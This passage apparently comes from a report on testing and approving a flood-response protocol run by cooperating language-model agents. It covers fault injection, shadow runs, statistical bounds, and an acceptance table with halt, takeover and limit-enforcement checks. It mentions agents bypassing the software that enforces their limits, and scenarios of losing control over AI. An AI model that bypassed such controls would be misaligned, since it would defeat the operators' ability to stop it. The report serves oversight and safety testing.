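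Denton, Texas, lost its gas supply and then had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations, according to NERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Report*. The report recommends protecting critical gas facilities from both manual and automatic power cuts. It also recommends separate circuits for the two kinds of cut, because operators had used circuits meant for automatic cuts to make manual ones. A map should therefore include resources that two safeguards share. People ordered the cuts, so requiring human approval would not have exposed the connection.

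### Simulation with faults

In a simulation, the agents act on a model of the valley while testers deliberately break parts of it, a method called *fault injection*. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of faulty communication between language-model agents, reports that fault injection has become a standard way to evaluate resilience because testers can control and repeat the failures.

The faults used in testing should include wrong data as well as missing data. In *AgentCheck* (2026), five agent configurations appear to have passed about nine in ten tests in which a tool failed, but only about half of those in which a tool returned bad data. None was an emergency agent, so the rates may not apply to agents responding to a flood. The pattern is still a reason to test agents with wrong data, such as an outdated road map, as thoroughly as with a broken link.

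Testers can also choose which faults to simulate by looking at past failures. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) studies agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. It bases its mix of faults on 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public software projects. The faults include plausible but wrong values, tools that hang silently, and retries that cause more retries. The valley's agencies could choose their own test faults from maintenance records and logs of past storms.

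When something goes wrong in a run after testers inject a fault, they need to know whether the fault caused it. The software in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) marks each injected fault in the same record as the agents' calls and messages.

Ordinary benchmark scores are a poor substitute for these tests. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares its benchmark with six existing ones for agents. Five of the six inject no faults, and the other does so only partly.

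A simulation would reveal the pump failure only if its model included the cable from the substation to the pumps. The agencies should therefore build the model from the dependency map and check it against measurements, such as how fast water rises in the low district when a pump stops.

### Shadow runs, exercises and limited live use

In a shadow run, the agents receive live data but have no access to gates, switches or message systems. Duty officers make their own decisions, and the agencies compare the two sets of decisions afterwards. This shows how often the trigger fires on dry days and whether the hospital's agent can cope with real bed reports. It cannot show feedback, because the agents' decisions don't change the data they receive. The grid operator's agent would record "substation off" while the real substation kept feeding the pumps, so the agencies would not notice the fault in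 the first draft. A year-long run may also be too short. If the valley floods on 1 day in 200, a year has about a one-in-six chance of containing no flood day, and a higher chance if flood days come in clusters.

A joint exercise adds people, phones and radios to the test. The agencies should halt each agent, take over by hand and send a correction to test phones. They should mark every message as an exercise, because a drill in Hawaii and a test scenario at NORAD both set off real responses. Reid and colleagues suggest mixing known errors into the requests sent to reviewers and counting how many the reviewers catch. When a case comes from past events, experts first work out the right answer without time pressure. The agencies can then see how many errors reviewers miss only because they are busy.

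Limited live use can begin with the pumps and the hospital generators, which the agencies can stop with little harm. They will probably assign extra staff to watch, but *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* warns that extra oversight during a pilot can hide coordination problems that emerge once it ends. The last weeks of the trial should therefore use normal staffing, including a night shift.

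### Testing agents that belong to different agencies

No single agency can assemble the whole system for a test, a problem Reid and colleagues call the *joint evaluation gap*. They recommend that the organisations' agreement require joint testing in a shared environment that resembles real use, with the results available to every participant.

Someone has to build and pay for such an environment, and it may have to connect products from vendors that follow different standards. The valley's agencies could share a simulated valley while each runs its agent on its own computers. They would exchange only the messages and actions they would exchange in a real flood.

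This arrangement also helps when an agent's configuration is hidden. The hospital network may refuse to disclose its agent's instructions for commercial or security reasons, but the other agencies can still observe how the agent behaves. The hospital network can publish a digital fingerprint of the instructions and settings to show that it later uses the same agent. The fingerprint does not reveal their content, but any change to them alters it.

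The fingerprint does not cover a model that runs on a vendor's computers. The vendor may update that model after the test, so the contract should fix the version or require notice before a change. If the two language-model agents in the valley each change six times a year, the agencies have a new combination about once a month. They cannot hold a full exercise each time, but they can rerun a set of automated simulations.

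An agency without access to the others' agents can build stand-ins for them. Reid and colleagues regard tests with stand-ins as weaker evidence, because the results depend on the agency's assumptions about the other agents. For example, if the county used copies of its own agent to play the hospital's, all the copies would interpret "evacuate" the same way, and the test would miss the misunderstanding that might arise between the two real agents.

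### Choosing scenarios beyond the expected flood

Planners tend to rehearse the crisis they already have in mind. Mengesha and colleagues give two examples. Terrorism featured in 12 of the 15 US National Planning Scenarios, which skewed the list of capabilities that officials derived from them. In the United Kingdom, pandemic influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19.

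Mengesha and colleagues tried to avoid this in their 2026 pilot of capability-based planning for AI crises by varying the scenarios systematically. They chose four classes of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats, and AI-enabled cyber threats. For each class, they picked three yes-or-no characteristics and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. The characteristics for cyber threats were whether someone intended the harm, whether access to the AI was concentrated, and whether the AI acted without human approval. If several scenarios fitted one combination, they preferred the more severe ones.

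They then rated the capabilities a government would need. For each capability in each scenario, they judged whether it applied, whether a government could improvise it in time, whether anything could replace it, how effective it would be, and what side effects it would have. Mobilising institutions and joint international action led under most decision rules. But when the rule counted only capabilities able to change the course of the crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, and containing deployed AI systems came first with 32%.

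Mengesha and colleagues write that they hold the ranking "lightly". Their pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities and relied on their own ratings instead of those of a large expert panel. The paper also gives the number of scenarios as 28 in one place and 29 in another. The method is more useful to the valley than the ranking is. The flood protocol has three characteristics of its own and eight scenarios.

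| Flood | Phones and data links | Duty officers | What the scenario tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Working | Available | The expected crisis |
| Real | Working | Overloaded | Whether the alert goes out in time |
| Real | Failed | Available | Defaults for missing confirmations |
| Real | Failed | Overloaded | Whether the automatic steps protect people |
| False | Working | Available | Whether officers reject the alert |
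| False | Working | Overloaded | Whether anyone stops the ambulance diversion |
| False | Failed | Available | Whether a correction reaches residents |
| False | Failed | Overloaded | How much harm the agents do before anyone can stop them |

An agency that rehearses only the first row of the table never tests a false activation. The table is also limited to characteristics that someone thought of. It omits the pumps' power supply, for example, so it cannot replace the dependency map.

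### What a series of successful runs proves

If the protocol fails with probability *p* in each run, the chance of *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 100 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, and after 300 such runs, about 1%. These limits are higher if any runs fail.

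| Independent runs | Upper bound with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

If the agencies repair a fault after run 250, they have changed the protocol and must start counting again.

The 95% describes confidence in the estimate. Deciding whether a failure rate of 1% is acceptable is a separate judgment about risk. *CORE-RL* (2026) makes this distinction in its method for certifying automated controllers. With two gauges, the protocol would activate about 24 times in ten years, based on 90 detected floods and 41 false activations over 55 years. The chance of at least one failure in those ten years is 21% if the failure rate is 1%, and 52% if it is 3%.

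The bound also applies only to cases like those tested. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), language models translated written descriptions into formal designs and corrected them after automatic checks. All 604 cases eventually passed, which gives an upper bound of about 0.5% on the failure rate. The paper limits this bound to the mix of cases and models it evaluated.

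Exercises are rarely independent. Suppose the agencies run ten scenarios 30 times each. If all 30 runs of a scenario always end the same way, the 300 runs amount to only ten independent tests, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%. The correct bound will usually lie between these two figures, because a language model's answers vary between runs of a scenario while the flood, the map and the instructions stay the same.

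Exercises are rarely representative either. Suppose the protocol always fails when the mobile network is down, which happens in one flood in ten. If the network works in all 300 test runs, the calculation puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 1%, although the real rate is 10%. Such calculations typically assume that tasks are independent and drawn from the conditions of real use, as *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out for language models. Testers often reset a model between tasks, but in a flood the county's agent would still be working from messages it received hours earlier.

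The agencies therefore need two sets of runs. To find faults, they should test all eight scenarios and add the worst conditions they can devise. To estimate a failure rate, they should test conditions in proportion to how often those conditions occur in real activations. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* suggests multiplying a failure rate from simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less realistic. Multiplying zero failures by any factor gives zero, so the agencies should apply the factor to the upper bound on the failure rate. With a factor of five, 300 runs without a failure give an upper bound of 5%.

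### The acceptance table

Power grids offer a model for deciding whether to accept a protocol. *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023) reproduces a NERC standard, approved by US regulators in 2017, for automatic schemes that protect the grid, for instance by disconnecting generators when a line fails. The owner of a scheme must get approval before putting it into service, and the reviewer checks for harmful interactions with other schemes. Unless a scheme can have only a limited impact, a single malfunction that triggers it by mistake must not start a cascade of failures, and a single failed component must not stop it from working.

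The reviewer is the organisation with the widest view of the regional grid, and it is unlikely to have a stake in the scheme. The valley has no such organisation, so its agencies could ask engineers and emergency managers from another region to review the protocol. This table lists what the reviewers would need to see.

| Requirement | Evidence | Pass mark | Finding that blocks approval |
|---|---|---|---|
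| No action disables a service that people need in the flood | Site inspection; trial with the riverside substation off | All pumps run at full load for 24 hours | The pumps stop when the substation goes off |
| The trigger usually means a flood | Gauge records; trace of shared power, links and software | At least 64% of alarms are real | All agents still rely on one gauge |
| The rules do not conflict | Software check of every combination of conditions | No conflicts or deadlocks | Some combination opens the gates without approval |
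| Agents respect their limits when data or links fail | 300 independent simulated runs with faults | No breaches (upper bound 1%) | An agent can bypass the software that enforces its limits |
| Officers can review the alert in time | Joint exercise at full workload with 20 false alerts | Officers answer within 30 minutes and catch 16 of the 20 | An officer has no power to refuse |
| Each agency can halt its agent and take over | Halt and manual operation in the exercise | The agent stops within 2 minutes; the gates hold their position | Staff cannot move the gates without the agent's network |
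| The county can correct a false alert | Message to test phones | The correction arrives within 5 minutes | Only the halted agent can send it |
| The agents in use are the ones tested | Signed record of models, instructions and tools | Every entry matches | An agency can change its agent without telling the others |

If the protocol misses a pass mark, the agencies may be able to restrict it instead of rejecting it. For example, if only 60% of alarms are real, the substation shutdown should wait for review, because review is the better choice when fewer than 64% are real. A blocking finding stops approval until the agencies have changed the design and repeated the test, however well the protocol does on the other rows. The planning pilot suggests that an average score would be misleading, because in some loss-of-control scenarios 12 of the 13 rated capabilities were indispensable, and the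 lack of any one of those 12 could defeat the response.

The first draft fails on the first row. To fix this, the water authority must give the pumps their own generators, above flood level and with enough fuel for the trial. The grid operator's agent must then wait for a meter reading from the pumps, as it does for the hospital's generators, before it switches off the substation. A cable from a neighbouring substation might cost less, but the grid operator may have to switch off that substation too as the flood spreads. The generators depend on fuel deliveries, so the agencies must add this dependency to the map and repeat both the simulation and the trial.

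An agency can also accept only part of the protocol. The hospital network might let its agent start the generators but keep ambulance diversion with a dispatcher until the agent passes its tests.

### Reviews after activations and changes

Approval applies only to the protocol and agents that the agencies tested. Under the NERC standard, the owners of a grid scheme must analyse its performance within 120 days each time it operates or fails to operate when expected. They must establish whether conditions justified the action, whether the scheme responded as designed, whether it solved the problem, and whether it caused any harm. If they find a deficiency, they have six months to submit a plan to correct it. The standard also requires a new evaluation at least every five years and a functional test at least every six years, or every twelve for schemes with limited impact.

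The valley may have another storm within a week, so its agencies need a first answer quickly. They can check the joint log for unexpected effects within two days and, until they finish the full review, require approval for any action that caused one.

The standard does not require new approval when an owner changes only a threshold, for example from 500 to 450 MW. The valley should not copy this exemption, because a new threshold can remove the margin between two agencies' rules, as happened with voltage limits in Spain. Language-model agents need even stricter treatment. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* points out that rewording an agent's instructions or adding a tool in effect gives testers a different agent.

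| Event | What the agencies do |
|---|---|
| Activation, real or false | Answer the four questions in the NERC standard, update the chance that an alarm is real, and record any action that caused another |
| Flood without an activation | Find out why the trigger missed it |
| New model, instructions or tool | Require approval for the agent's actions until it passes the simulations and a shadow run |
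| New threshold or equipment | Repeat the desk check, update the map and rerun the affected simulations |
| Expiry date | Hold another joint exercise before renewing the protocol |

A vendor may withdraw an old model before the agencies have finished testing its replacement. The county should therefore keep a way for its duty officer to send a prepared alert without any language model, and use that method in every exercise.
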